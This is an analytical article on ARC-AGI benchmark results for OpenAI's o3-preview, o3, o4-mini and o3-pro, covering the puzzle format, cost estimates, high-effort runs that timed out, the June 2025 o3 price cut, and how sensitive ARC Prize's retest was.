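# ARC-AGI tests of OpenAI's released o3 and o4-mini, and the o3 price cut of 2025

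## The benchmark and the December 2024 test of o3-preview

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle benchmarks for artificial intelligence. The computer scientist François Chollet published the first set in 2019 to test whether a system can solve problems it could not have prepared for. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, now maintains the benchmarks and tests commercial models on them. On 20 December 2024 it announced that o3, a model OpenAI had not yet released, had scored 75.7% in one configuration and 87.5% in another. OpenAI's GPT-4o had reached 5% earlier that year, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). ARC Prize now calls the December version o3-preview. The o3 that OpenAI put on sale in April 2025 was a different model and scored much lower. In June 2025 OpenAI cut the released model's price by 80%,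 and ARC Prize tested it again.

### The puzzles

*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the format of an ARC-AGI task. The solver sees two or more demonstration pairs (usually about three), each an input grid and the output grid it turns into. A grid can be as large as 30 by 30 cells, and each cell holds one of ten values. People see the values as colours, but language models get them as digits, as Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, notes in *OpenAI's o3* (Interconnects, 2024). The solver has to infer the rule that turns every input into its output, apply it to one or more new test inputs, and produce the complete output grid for each. It gets two attempts per test input.

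One public puzzle contains single blue squares and some coloured rectangles. In *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, Willison (2024) interprets the solution as drawing a line between the blue squares and colouring blue any rectangle the line crosses. Every task has its own rule, so memorising old ones should not help much, and none needs language or factual knowledge beyond basics such as counting and recognising an object. Two people who tried the original private tasks scored 97% and 98%.

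ARC-AGI-1, the 2019 benchmark, has 400 public training tasks, 400 public evaluation tasks and two unpublished sets of 100 tasks each, one private and one "semi-private". Entrants to the ARC Prize competition submit code that runs offline, so the private tasks stay with the organisers. Testing an OpenAI model, however, requires sending the tasks to OpenAI's servers. Mitchell (2024) explains in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* that the organisers did not want to expose the private tasks to companies that might train on them, so in 2024 they added the semi-private set for testing such models. ARC Prize requires the companies to agree not to retain these tasks, but accepts that some may leak anyway.

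All the headline scores for o3-preview come from those 100 semi-private tasks. Some tasks have more than one test input, so a set of 100 can produce a score like 75.7%. Mitchell thought 100 tasks were too few for strong conclusions. If the tasks were independent draws from a larger pool, the standard error on a score of 75.7% would be about four percentage points. Small differences between models on this set therefore mean little, but the gap between o3-preview and GPT-4o was large.

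ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with the same grids and two attempts but harder rules. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced it, gives "objects fall down" as a typical rule from the older benchmark. In the new tasks, several rules may apply at once, or each step may depend on the result of the previous one. The colour of a shape's outline may decide which side of the grid the shape belongs on. Some tasks define their own symbols, such as a coloured rectangle with holes that sets the colour of every shape with the same number of holes.

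The designers also removed tasks that had been solved by brute force, where a program tries one transformation after another until something fits. Together, the entries to a 2020 competition had solved 49% of the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks, largely by this method. The semi-private set now has 120 tasks, and at least two members of the public solved each of them within two attempts, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2*, the benchmark's home page. The average participant solved 66% of the tasks they tried.

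### Effort, samples and cost

Models like o3 write out a long stretch of reasoning before they answer. They write it in tokens, units of text that are often part of a word. Customers never see the reasoning tokens but pay for them at the output rate, according to OpenAI's developer guide. A setting called reasoning effort controls how much the model reasons. In the released o3, it can be low, medium or high, and low saves time and tokens.

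A sample is one separate attempt at a task, and a tester can run the same prompt many times and combine the results into one answer. The tester can therefore use more computing power on a puzzle either by letting each attempt run longer or by making more attempts.

OpenAI did not explain in December 2024 how it combined o3-preview's samples. Mitchell and Lambert both understood it as a vote in which the most frequent answer wins. Chollet guessed that the system searched through possible chains of reasoning and used a second model to judge them, but he said this was speculation.

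Cost per task is simple arithmetic:

cost per task = (tokens used × price per token) ÷ number of tasks

ARC Prize calculates cost from public retail prices, which works well enough for models on sale, but o3-preview was never sold. The foundation's *Official Testing Policy* ignores what a model costs its maker to run and caps spending at $10,000 per run. (The policy is undated, but it links to results for GPT-6 Astra, so this is the wording of late 2026. The public leaderboard already had a $10,000 limit in December 2024.) ARC Prize reports cost to allow a comparison with people, whom it had paid roughly $5 a task.

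### Two runs, 6 samples and 1,024

At OpenAI's direction, ARC Prize tested o3-preview at two levels of computing power. With 6 samples per task, the model scored 75.7% on the semi-private set and used 33.5 million tokens. With 1,024 samples, it scored 87.5% and used 5.7 billion tokens. ARC Prize reported that the second run used about 172 times as much compute. The time per task rose only from 1.3 to 13.8 minutes, so much of the extra work must have run in parallel.

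Both runs averaged about 56,000 tokens per attempt (total tokens divided by the number of samples). The larger run used its additional compute to make more attempts, which roughly halved the share of the test that o3-preview got wrong, from 24.3% to 12.5%.

These numbers bear on the disagreement about how the model worked. Lambert used a cost of about $5,000 per task and OpenAI's price for o1, the predecessor of o3, to calculate that the model generated 80 million tokens per answer. That is far too many for one response, but split across 1,024 attempts, it comes to an ordinary length for a reasoning model. He concluded that an exotic search wasn't needed to explain the cost. I think he is right about the cost, but a search inside each attempt would leave the same totals, so this doesn't rule out Chollet's guess.

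o3-preview scored higher on the 400 public evaluation tasks, reaching 82.8% with 6 samples and 91.5% with 1,024. The blue-square puzzle is among the tasks it failed even with 1,024 samples.

Earlier models in OpenAI's reasoning series scored lower than o3-preview. Lambert reproduces a list from Knoop that has o1-preview at 21%, o1 on its high setting at 32% and o1 pro at about 50%. These scores are not fully comparable with o3-preview's, because OpenAI had trained o3-preview on part of the public ARC-AGI-1 training set.

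ARC Prize calls the 6-sample run "low compute" and the 1,024-sample run "high compute", and its results table lists the same runs under "high" and "low" efficiency, respectively. None of these labels is a reasoning effort setting, though they are easily mistaken for one. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released o3 scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. The 41% is not from a rerun of the "low compute" test, in which o3-preview scored 75.7%.

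### Three prices for the same tokens

ARC Prize has priced the December runs three times, always using the same token counts, so the cost depends only on the price per token. On the semi-private set, the runs used about 335,000 tokens per task with 6 samples and 57 million with 1,024.

| Price used | Per million tokens | Per task, 6 samples | Per task, 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (December 2024) | $60 | about $20 | about $3,400 |
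| o1-pro (March 2025) | $600 | about $200 | about $34,000 |
| o3-pro (December 2025) | $80 | about $27 | $4,560 |

The first rate has to be calculated from the reported cost and token count. Willison recorded that the original report gave a cost of $6,677 for the 6-sample run on the public tasks. That run used 111 million tokens, so the rate was about $60 per million, the same as OpenAI's output price for o1. ARC Prize gave no dollar figure for the 1,024-sample runs at the time, so readers made their own estimates. Willison multiplied $6,677 by 172 and got about $1.15 million for the public set. At the same rate, the published count of 9.5 billion tokens for that run gives only about half as much. That count is about 86 times the count for the 6-sample public run, whereas the counts for the two semi-private runs differ by a factor of 170. ARC Prize does not explain the discrepancy.

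In March 2025 OpenAI began selling developers o1-pro, a version of o1 that uses more compute. *Have Some Spare Cash?* (Crouse, 2025) lists the price per million output tokens as $60 for o1 and $600 for o1-pro. On 24 March ARC Prize switched its cost estimate for o3-preview to the o1-pro rate, which raised the estimate tenfold. Knoop told TechCrunch, in a story reprinted by BusinessGhana, that o1-pro was the closer comparison because of how much compute o3-preview had used at test time, and called the figure a proxy.

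This proxy may overstate the cost. Lambert cites a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that o1-pro runs several attempts in parallel and picks the most common answer. If so, its price per token may already cover attempts that don't appear on the customer's bill. The token counts for o3-preview include every attempt, as the constant 56,000 tokens per sample indicates, so in that case multiplying them by the o1-pro price would charge for the repeated attempts twice. OpenAI has not published enough about either model to confirm this or rule it out.

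The rate also determines whether the 75.7% score falls within the spending cap. The whole 6-sample run on the semi-private set costs about $2,000 at $60 per million tokens, but about $20,000, twice the cap, at $600.

The third estimate dates from 10 December 2025. ARC Prize had promised in March to update its figures once o3 had an official price, but it instead used the price of o3-pro, a variant that uses more compute than ordinary o3. *O3 is 80% cheaper and introducing o3-pro* (edwinarbus, 2025), the June announcement on OpenAI's developer forum, gives that price as $80 per million output tokens. This brought the estimated cost of the 6-sample run back down to about $27 a task.

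In its update, ARC Prize missed the row for the 6-sample run on the public set. The table still lists that run at $66,772, or $167 a task, which is the o1-pro rate. At the o3-pro rate it would be about $8,900, or $22 a task. As listed, the larger run on the public set therefore appears only 11 times as expensive as the smaller one. The *ARC-AGI-2* paper of May 2025 also gives older figures. It lists $200 a task for the smaller run, in line with the o1-pro rate, but $20,000 for the larger, which matches none of the three rates.

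### Ord's objection

Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University, was sceptical of the o3-preview result before any of the repricing. ARC Prize plots scores against cost on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step to the right multiplies the cost by the same factor, so a steady climb means that each further gain costs several times more than the last. Ord pointed out in *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought, January 2025) that o3-preview cost far more than the o1 models as well as scoring higher. The 6-sample run used more than 10 times the compute of o1 on its low setting, and the 1,024-sample run more than 1,000 times. OpenAI had published no result for the two models at equal cost. Ord still thought, tentatively, that o3-preview was somewhat better for the money than the o1 trend would predict.

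The March repricing removed most of that advantage by moving o3-preview a factor of ten to the right on the chart while leaving the o1 models where they were. In a thread on 2 April, Ord (2025) wrote that o3-preview was now "barely above the o1 trend", and that its training on ARC tasks could easily account for the remaining difference. Ord was more impressed by o3-mini, a smaller model whose results broke the trend at a thousandth of the compute. Ord also wrote that the 1,024-sample run generated about 137 pages per attempt, or 43 million words per puzzle, roughly the length of the Encyclopaedia Britannica.

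The April version of the argument depends on the o1-pro price. At $27 a task, o3-preview moves most of the way back to its January position and regains the advantage Ord saw then. That comparison is also imperfect, because it sets a 2025 price for o3-preview against 2024 prices for o1. The January complaint holds up better, because no price change can make up for the missing test at equal compute.

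Ord's January forecast has proved less accurate. Ord estimated that the cost of a given level of performance falls about fourfold a year. At that rate, a thousandfold drop, enough to bring the 1,024-sample result near the cost of a human solver, would take about five years. In December 2025 ARC Prize verified a score of 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro at $11.64 a task. ARC Prize calculated, in a passage Willison quotes, that this was a 390-fold improvement in efficiency in one year, assuming that o3-preview cost about $4,500 a task. The factor would be about 290 using the o1 price and about 2,900 using the o1-pro price.

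## The April 2025 tests of the released o3 and o4-mini

OpenAI released o3 and a smaller reasoning model, o4-mini, on 16 April 2025, and ARC Prize published tests of both on 22 April. ARC Prize varied only the reasoning effort, running each model at low, medium and high. For the December test, OpenAI had told ARC Prize to set a number of samples as well as a reasoning effort, according to ARC Prize's June 2025 review, *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*.

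ARC Prize ran each of the six combinations of model and reasoning effort on 740 tasks, for a total of 4,440 data points. It does not break down the 740, but the number matches the combined size of the public evaluation and semi-private sets of both benchmarks. Those sets contain 500 tasks from ARC-AGI-1 and, according to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), 240 from ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize reported scores only for the semi-private tasks and released the models' responses to the public ones. A model gets partial credit if it answers only some of a task's test inputs correctly, and no credit if it returns no answer.

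| Model and effort | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| o3, low | 41% | 1.9% |
| o3, medium | 53% | 2.9% |
| o3, high | no score | no score |
| o4-mini, low | 21% | 1.6% |
| o4-mini, medium | 42% | 2.3% |
| o4-mini, high | no score | no score |

ARC Prize's summary of the results gives o4-mini 41% at medium effort, while its table gives 42%. The difference is due to rounding, as the *ARC-AGI-2* paper lists 41.8%. o3 scored 53% at medium effort, but it returned answers to only 93 of the 100 ARC-AGI-1 tasks, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong. If o3 had solved all seven, it would have scored 60%.

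Even at 53%, o3 was the strongest publicly available model that ARC Prize had tested. The *ARC-AGI-2* paper's table from May 2025 lists o3-mini at 34.5% on high effort, o1-pro at 23.3% on low effort and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 at 21.2%. The only higher entry, at 56%, is a program that the ARChitects, winners of the 2024 ARC Prize competition, built for these puzzles. ARC Prize wrote that models with a single chain of reasoning typically scored no higher than around 30% and that o3 had doubled this, though the ratio is closer to 1.8. ARC Prize suggested that o3 might use better sampling or optimisation, but called this speculative.

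The ARC-AGI-2 scores are almost useless for comparing the two models. On 120 tasks, 1.6% is about two tasks and 2.9% is about three and a half. The benchmark's designers treat scores below 5%, or six tasks, as noise, because a model can gain a few points from patterns that happen to fit. Icecuber, a program from the 2020 competition, also scored 1.6%.

### The failed high-effort runs

At high effort, most requests timed out or produced no response. ARC Prize expected 440 answers from the two models on the two semi-private sets and received 92.

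| High-effort run | Tasks returned | Accuracy on those tasks |
|---|---|---|
| o3, ARC-AGI-1 | 37 of 100 | 82% |
| o4-mini, ARC-AGI-1 | 29 of 100 | 89% |
| o3, ARC-AGI-2 | 15 of 120 | 6% |
| o4-mini, ARC-AGI-2 | 11 of 120 | 18% |

ARC Prize published these figures for transparency, asked readers not to report them as results and kept the runs off its leaderboard. o3's 82% represents about 30 of 37 tasks. If o3 had failed the other 63, its score would have been 30%, and if it had solved them all, 93%. The 82% therefore does not show that the released o3 came close to o3-preview, which had scored 87.5% in its larger run. The same calculation for o4-mini gives a range of 26% to 97%.

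ARC Prize's usual rule for missing answers would have given o3 a score of 30%, less than it scored at low effort. The rule lowers a score only slightly when seven answers are missing, but with 63 missing, the score mostly measures how many requests failed.

ARC Prize found two signs that the 37 tasks were not a random selection, which makes the 82% a less reliable estimate. Earlier answers were more accurate than later ones, and the tasks that never returned an answer were ones the models tended to fail at lower reasoning effort. A hard puzzle takes more reasoning, so it is more likely to hit a time limit and drop out of the average. The return rate was also lower on the harder benchmark, where o3 answered only 12.5% of the ARC-AGI-2 tasks, compared with 37% of the ARC-AGI-1 tasks.

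This selection also means that the two models' scores can't be compared. o4-mini scored seven points higher than o3, but it returned fewer tasks, and not necessarily the same ones.

ARC Prize called the partial figures an upper bound at best and expected them to fall with broader testing. That prediction is sensible if the missing tasks are harder, though the strict upper bound for o3 is still 93%.

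### Longer answers were more often wrong

ARC Prize then compared token use and response times to find out why o3 had failed to answer at high effort. Accuracy fell as response time rose, and wrong answers tended to use more tokens than correct ones. These patterns are closely related because the models generated tokens at a fairly steady speed, which also means that a time limit works much like a token limit. However, o3-mini and o4-mini ran faster at low effort than at their higher settings. ARC Prize suspected a difference in the algorithm but could not identify it.

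ARC Prize interpreted this to mean that the model reaches a conclusion sooner, or with more confidence, on easier tasks, and suggested that response length might therefore be a way to estimate a task's difficulty. Other research from the same month supports this. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) found that longer reasoning went with lower accuracy and lower stated confidence on two sets of graduate-level questions. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) also linked longer responses to more errors on six mathematics benchmarks. Responses that ran into the 32,000-token limit were almost always wrong, but the trend also held among complete responses that ended well short of the limit.

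These results don't show that extra reasoning makes a model worse, because a difficult puzzle can cause both a long answer and a wrong one. *Re²* (2026) removed the effect of difficulty by comparing 128 responses to each problem, and the longer responses were still less accurate. Its proposed explanation is that the model starts in the wrong direction, keeps writing and rarely recovers. *Re²* tested this by having the model continue from the opening part of a wrong response. For most wrong responses, the first 20% was enough to lower accuracy significantly.

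ARC Prize also compared o3 at medium and high effort on the same tasks. On tasks it solved at both settings, o3 consistently used more tokens at high effort. ARC Prize therefore recommended medium as the default for users who care about cost, and high for those who need the most accuracy. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reported that higher effort often only raises costs.

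The April data could not support that conclusion. ARC Prize could compare the settings only on tasks for which o3 had returned an answer at high effort, and these were mostly the easy ones. High effort cannot improve the result on a task that o3 already solves at medium effort, so any benefit would have to come from harder tasks, most of which were missing from the comparison.

*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), a later study with more complete data, covers eight models on four benchmarks. Higher effort often raised the overall success rate, but it also made simple tasks much more expensive, and sometimes a model failed a task that it had solved at a lower setting.

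### The completed high-effort runs

The June review contains full high-effort scores. On ARC-AGI-1, o3 scored 60.8% and o4-mini 58.7%. On ARC-AGI-2 they scored 6.5% and 6.1%.

The partial ARC-AGI-1 figures had therefore been too high by 21 points for o3 and 30 points for o4-mini. If o3 again solved about 30 of the 37 tasks it had returned in April, it solved roughly 48% of the other 63. On the same assumption, o4-mini solved roughly 46% of its 71 missing tasks. Both models did far worse on the missing tasks than on those returned in April, as ARC Prize had expected.

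On ARC-AGI-2, o4-mini's score fell from 18% to 6.1%, but o3's rose from 6% to 6.5%, even though ARC Prize described o3's earlier score as an upper bound. The discrepancy matters little, since that earlier score represents one task out of 15.

ARC Prize attributes the timeouts to its test software, which used only synchronous requests, in which a program keeps the connection open until the whole answer arrives. A model that reasons for several minutes can exceed the time allowed for the connection. The alternative at the time was streaming, in which the server sends the answer in pieces as the model writes it. ARC Prize also mentions a newer OpenAI option called background mode, which lets the program submit a task, disconnect and check back later for the result. OpenAI recommends it in its documentation for tasks that take several minutes, because it avoids timeouts.

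This account explains why the failures were concentrated at high effort, why more answers were missing on the harder benchmark and why the same models could later complete the runs. It also means that the blank rows in the April table came from a connection problem and are not evidence that the models were unable to answer. ARC Prize argued that if even easy puzzles timed out on the default settings, reasoning models were less ready to use as products than ordinary language models.

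ARC Prize has not said when or how it completed the runs. The *ARC-AGI-2* paper's table of top models, dated 14 May 2025, includes o3 and o4-mini only at medium effort, although the high-effort scores would have put both models at the top. ARC Prize dates the June review to 5 June but must have changed its score tables later, because they include o3-pro, which is still "upcoming" in the text. ARC Prize could have added the high-effort scores later too, but it recommends in the text that readers who want the highest accuracy use o3 at medium or high effort, so it probably had usable results by 5 June.

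OpenAI introduced background mode at about the right time, in *New tools and features in the Responses API*, and Microsoft (2025) described a similar feature for its own developers on 27 May. Simply retrying failed requests might also have been enough. ARC Prize's *Testing systems with ARC-AGI* (2024), the guide to its test software, describes automatic retries and an option for streaming. However, this description is from a January 2026 version, so it doesn't show what ARC Prize used in the spring of 2025.

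The method could have affected the scores slightly. If the software repeated each failed request until an answer arrived within the time limit, it would have discarded the longest attempts at each task and kept a shorter one. *Re²* found that shorter attempts at the same problem tend to be more accurate, so this would push the score up. Background mode would not have this effect, because it lets every attempt finish.

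Connection failures also affected later tests. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reports that a system built on OpenAI's models scored 72.9% on the semi-private set and 76.1% on the public one. Land attributes part of the difference to OpenAI's API, which was unstable during the semi-private run and caused many failures and retries.

### What each step in effort gained

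The completed runs give both models an ARC-AGI-1 score at every setting. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* provides a useful comparison with its 2026 tests of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model.

| Model | Low | Medium | High | Low to medium | Medium to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 41% | 53% | 60.8% | +12 | +8 |
| o4-mini | 21% | 42% | 58.7% | +21 | +17 |
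| GPT-OSS-120B | 25% | 51% | 72% | +26 | +21 |

The GPT-OSS-120B scores themselves are not directly comparable, because they are averages over single attempts at the 400 public training tasks. The gains in score are more informative and resemble those of o4-mini.

Raising the effort level helped o4-mini much more than o3. o4-mini trailed o3 by 20 points at low effort and 11 at medium. At high effort the gap was 2 points, which is too small to rank the models on 100 tasks. o4-mini at medium effort matched o3 at low effort, and o4-mini at high effort outscored o3 at medium.

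The individual gains for o3 are less certain. If each score came from a separate random draw of 100 tasks, the difference between two scores would have a standard error of about seven points. The real uncertainty is probably smaller, because every run used the same tasks. By this rough measure, both of o4-mini's gains are clear, as is o3's total gain of 20 points from low to high effort, but o3's 8-point gain from medium to high is not. Up to 7 of those 8 points could come from tasks that had no answer at medium effort, if o3 solved them at high effort.

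The Decoder quoted Mike Knoop as saying there was "no compelling reason to use low if you care about accuracy". The scores for both models support this. They also show that high effort helped more than the April comparison suggested, at least for o4-mini.

Each model gained fewer points going from medium to high effort than from low to medium. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes this as the typical pattern, with scores levelling off as thinking time increases. For o4-mini, however, the smaller gain mostly reflects the smaller number of tasks left to solve. Going from low to medium removed 27% of its errors, and going from medium to high removed 29% of the remaining errors. For o3, the shares were 20% and 17%. A model near the top of the scale has almost nothing left to gain. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at both high and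 maximum effort.

On ARC-AGI-2, each model solved about one more task at medium effort than at low, a difference well within the noise. High effort added another four or five, bringing o3 to about eight tasks out of 120 and o4-mini to about seven, just above the designers' 5% threshold of six tasks. Claude Opus 4 led the June table with 8.6%, or about ten tasks.

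## The June 2025 price cut and the retest of o3

On 10 June 2025 OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80%, from $10 to $2 per million input tokens and from $40 to $8 per million output tokens. The discounted rate for cached input, which is text that OpenAI has already processed and can reuse, also fell by 80%, to $0.50 per million tokens.

OpenAI now charged the same for o3 as for GPT-4.1, which does no extended reasoning (Willison, 2025). The cut also made o3 more competitive with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had been much cheaper at similar performance, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI cuts o3 model prices by 80% and launches o3-pro today*. VentureBeat (2025) reported that Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, had spent $390 running all its tests on the cheaper o3, compared with $971 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At the old price, the same o3 tokens would have cost about $1,950.

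### The suspicion that o3 had changed

OpenAI released o3-pro on the same day, at ten times the new price of o3. Some developers suspected that OpenAI had weakened the ordinary o3 to make the cut possible. In *OpenAI dropped price of o3*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one of them compared the move to relabelling regular bags of chips as "Family Size" and then shrinking the regular bag.

A company can make a model cheaper to run by quantising it, which means storing its weights (the numbers it learned in training) at lower precision. The model then needs less memory and usually runs faster. Mild quantisation often reduces accuracy only slightly, so customers might not notice it.

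The forum thread also included two different ratings for o3 on Codeforces, a competitive programming site. OpenAI had reported 2706 when it launched the model in April, but the page for o3-pro listed o3 at 2517. Another developer then found a footnote in which OpenAI explained that it had switched to a harder set of questions because the old one was close to saturation. The 189-point drop is therefore not evidence of a weaker model, though it doesn't rule one out.

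OpenAI's announcement, posted by edwinarbus, attributed the cut to improvements in the "inference stack", the system that runs the model for customers, and described o3 as the "Same exact model—just cheaper". The next day, Ted Sanders, a research manager at OpenAI, wrote in a comment that Willison (2025) reproduced, "Not quantized. Weights are the same." Sanders added that OpenAI would release a changed model under a new name, because silent changes would annoy its API customers. The one exception was chatgpt-4o-latest, a name that OpenAI explicitly allows to refer to changing versions.

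The suspicion also depends on o3's price closely following the cost of running it. OpenAI has not published that cost, and competition from Gemini gave it a reason to accept a lower margin, which could account for part of the cut.

Sanders's comment leaves open the possibility that OpenAI kept the weights but made o3 stop reasoning sooner at a given effort setting. That would hardly fit the description "same exact model", but it would be easy to check, because o3 would use fewer tokens on the same tasks.

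### What the retest could detect

ARC Prize ran o3-2025-04-16 again after the cut and wrote on X that it had "observed no difference in performance". The technology news site BleepingComputer covered the retest on 12 June (10alert, 2025). Its article, which Digitpatrox reposted as *ChatGPT o3 API 80% price drop has no impact on performance*, concludes that the retest confirms OpenAI did not swap out the model, but gives no scores, reasoning effort, token counts or number of tasks.

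That conclusion is too strong for a test of this size. If ARC Prize repeated the medium-effort run on the 100 semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks, where o3 had scored 53% in April, the difference between two independent runs would have a standard error of about 7 points (√2 × √(0.53 × 0.47 ÷ 100)), as with the effort settings. Two runs of an unchanged model would differ by up to about 14 points 95% of the time. A fall from 53% to 30% would very probably have been noticeable, but a fall to 48% would probably have looked like chance variation.

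If OpenAI had served o4-mini under o3's name, ARC Prize might not have noticed from total scores alone at medium effort, where o4-mini had scored 11 points below o3. The switch would have been much easier to detect at low effort, where o4-mini trailed by 20 points, and nearly impossible to detect at high effort, where it trailed by 2. ARC-AGI-2 would have been little use at low or medium effort, because o3 had solved only two to four of the 120 tasks, which left its score almost no room to fall.

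Missing answers also complicate the comparison. The April score of 53% counts seven tasks as wrong because o3 returned no answer. If all 100 answers arrived in June and o3 solved half of those seven, its score would rise by three or four points. That rise could hide a real loss of the same size.

Comparing the two runs task by task would be more sensitive. The 14-point range is calculated as if each run had drawn its own 100 tasks. With the same tasks in both runs, o3 should solve many of the easy ones twice and fail many of the hard ones twice, so only tasks with different results provide evidence of a change. If the model is unchanged, each of these is as likely to have gone from wrong to right as from right to wrong. On 100 tasks, the standard error of the score difference, in percentage points, is then the square root of the number of tasks whose results changed.

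| Tasks with a different result | Standard error | Range expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7 points | ±14 points |
| 20 | 4.5 points | ±9 points |
| 10 | 3 points | ±6 points |

The top row assumes that the two runs are independent. A model that solved a random 53% of tasks in each run would get different results on about 50 tasks in 100. The true number for o3 is probably lower.

For example, a drop from 53% to 45% would be well within the noise if we compared only the totals. But if nine tasks had gone from right to wrong and only one from wrong to right, the drop would be hard to dismiss, because an unchanged model would produce a split at least that uneven, in either direction, only about 2% of the time.

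Adding the 400 public evaluation tasks, for which ARC Prize had apparently released o3's April responses, would also narrow the expected range, to about ±4 points if results changed on one task in five. Anyone with API access could run o3 on the public tasks.

Repeating the June run would help less, because there is only one April run to compare it with. Even averaging an unlimited number of June runs would reduce the error by only about 30%. Under its current policy, ARC Prize uses a single run, and it tries to limit how often it exposes the semi-private tasks.

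The retest is therefore reasonable evidence against a drastic reduction in o3's abilities, but weak evidence against mild quantisation, which might lower the score by only a point or two. Sanders's direct denial is better evidence against quantisation. It comes from the company selling the model, but neither the Codeforces ratings nor the retest contradicts it.

### Costs per task after the cut

In ARC Prize's April results, o3 cost $1.22 per task on ARC-AGI-2 at low effort and $2.52 at medium. If o3 kept using the same number of tokens, the June price cut lowered those costs to about $0.24 and about $0.50.

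o4-mini did not get cheaper. It cost $1.10 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens at launch, as Willison recorded, and OpenAI's *o4-mini*, the model's page in the developer documentation, still listed those prices in May 2026. The whole change in the comparison therefore comes from o3.

| Effort | o3, old price | o3, new price | o4-mini | o3 relative to o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
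| Low | $1.22 | $0.24 | $0.05 | from 24 times to 5 times |
| Medium | $2.52 | $0.50 | $0.23 | from 11 times to 2.2 times |
| High | $4.17 | $0.834 | $0.856 | from 4.9 times to about equal |

The high-effort costs come from ARC Prize's June review, except for the $4.17, which is five times the new cost. The review is dated 5 June, five days before the price cut, but its $0.834 cost for o3 must reflect the new price. At the old price, that cost would mean o3 used only a third as many tokens at high effort as at medium, but ARC Prize found in April that high effort consistently used more. At the new price, it means o3 used about 1.7 times as many. The o3 cost, like the o3-pro scores, must therefore come from a later revision of the page.

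The cost gap between the models narrows at higher effort because o4-mini's token use grows faster. After the cut, o3 cost 1.8 times as much per token as o4-mini. It also used about 20% more tokens at medium effort, but at high effort it used only about half as many, which was enough to cancel out o4-mini's lower price. If the whole bill is counted as output tokens, o3 used roughly 104,000 per task at high effort and o4-mini used roughly 195,000.

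In April ARC Prize had called o4-mini the most cost-efficient model, and at the old prices it was clearly a better buy than o3. At high effort, o4-mini scored 58.7% on ARC-AGI-1, compared with 53% for o3 at medium effort, and it cost about a third as much per task on ARC-AGI-2 ($0.856 against $2.52). The price cut removed most of this advantage. o3 at low effort and o4-mini at medium now cost almost the same per task on ARC-AGI-2, $0.24 and $0.23, and had scored 41% and 42% on ARC-AGI-1. o3 at medium effort now falls between o4-mini's medium and high settings in both cost and score. These comparisons use costs from ARC-AGI-2 and scores from ARC-AGI-1 because ARC Prize's April table had no costs for ARC-AGI-1.

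The June review gives ARC-AGI-1 costs at high effort, where o3 and o4-mini scored about the same: $0.50 a task for o3 and $0.406 for o4-mini. The price cut left o3 more expensive than o4-mini but made it cheaper than two competing models. At the old price, o3 would have cost about $2.50 a task, twice as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at $1.25. At $0.50, it was slightly cheaper than Gemini 2.5 Pro, at $0.569, and scored 60.8% to Gemini's 33%.

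### o3-pro

o3-pro costs $20 per million input tokens and $80 per million output tokens. ARC Prize's review recommended it for the highest accuracy before OpenAI had released it, but the scores that ARC Prize later added to the same page do not support paying extra for it.

| Model, high effort | ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per task | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 60.8% | $0.50 | 6.5% | $0.834 |
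| o3-pro | 59.3% | $4.16 | 4.9% | $7.55 |

o3-pro cost about eight times as much as o3 on ARC-AGI-1 and nine times as much on ARC-AGI-2, and it scored slightly lower on both. The differences are too small to show that it was worse. On ARC-AGI-2 they amount to about two tasks out of 120. For the same reason, the ARC-AGI-1 result does not exclude a modest advantage for o3-pro.

Timeouts could also have lowered o3-pro's score. OpenAI recommended running it in background mode to prevent them, and ARC Prize does not report how many answers the model returned.

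o3-pro's price per token was ten times that of o3, but its cost per task was only eight or nine times as high, so OpenAI must have billed for fewer tokens than with o3, about 17% fewer on ARC-AGI-1 and 9% fewer on ARC-AGI-2. If o3-pro used more compute, much of the extra work did not appear as tokens on the bill, and the higher price per token presumably paid for it. This would fit a system that makes several attempts in parallel, with OpenAI charging for only one, as SemiAnalysis had reported of o1-pro, though other designs could produce the same bill.

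If so, ARC Prize's current estimate for o3-preview, which uses the o3-pro rate, has the same double-counting problem as the o1-pro estimate.

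## Why the released o3 scored lower than o3-preview

OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different model from the one ARC Prize had tested in December 2024. ARC Prize also reported that the released model accepts images as well as text and has less compute at test time, and that OpenAI tuned it for chat and other products but did not train it directly on ARC tasks. ARC Prize did not estimate how much each difference mattered, and comparing the two models' scores can't isolate any one of them because they all changed at once.

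### Less compute

The Decoder compared o3-preview's 76% at "low compute" with the released o3's 41% at "low", but the two settings aren't equivalent. "Low compute" meant 6 samples per task, and "low" was a reasoning effort setting. It is fairer to compare the models by the number of tokens they used.

At high effort, the released o3 used at most 62,500 output tokens per task on ARC-AGI-1, given the $0.50 per task that ARC Prize reported and the June price of $8 per million output tokens. The true figure is slightly lower because part of the $0.50 paid for input. If the prompts for a task came to 10,000 tokens, they would cost $0.02 and lower the maximum to 60,000.

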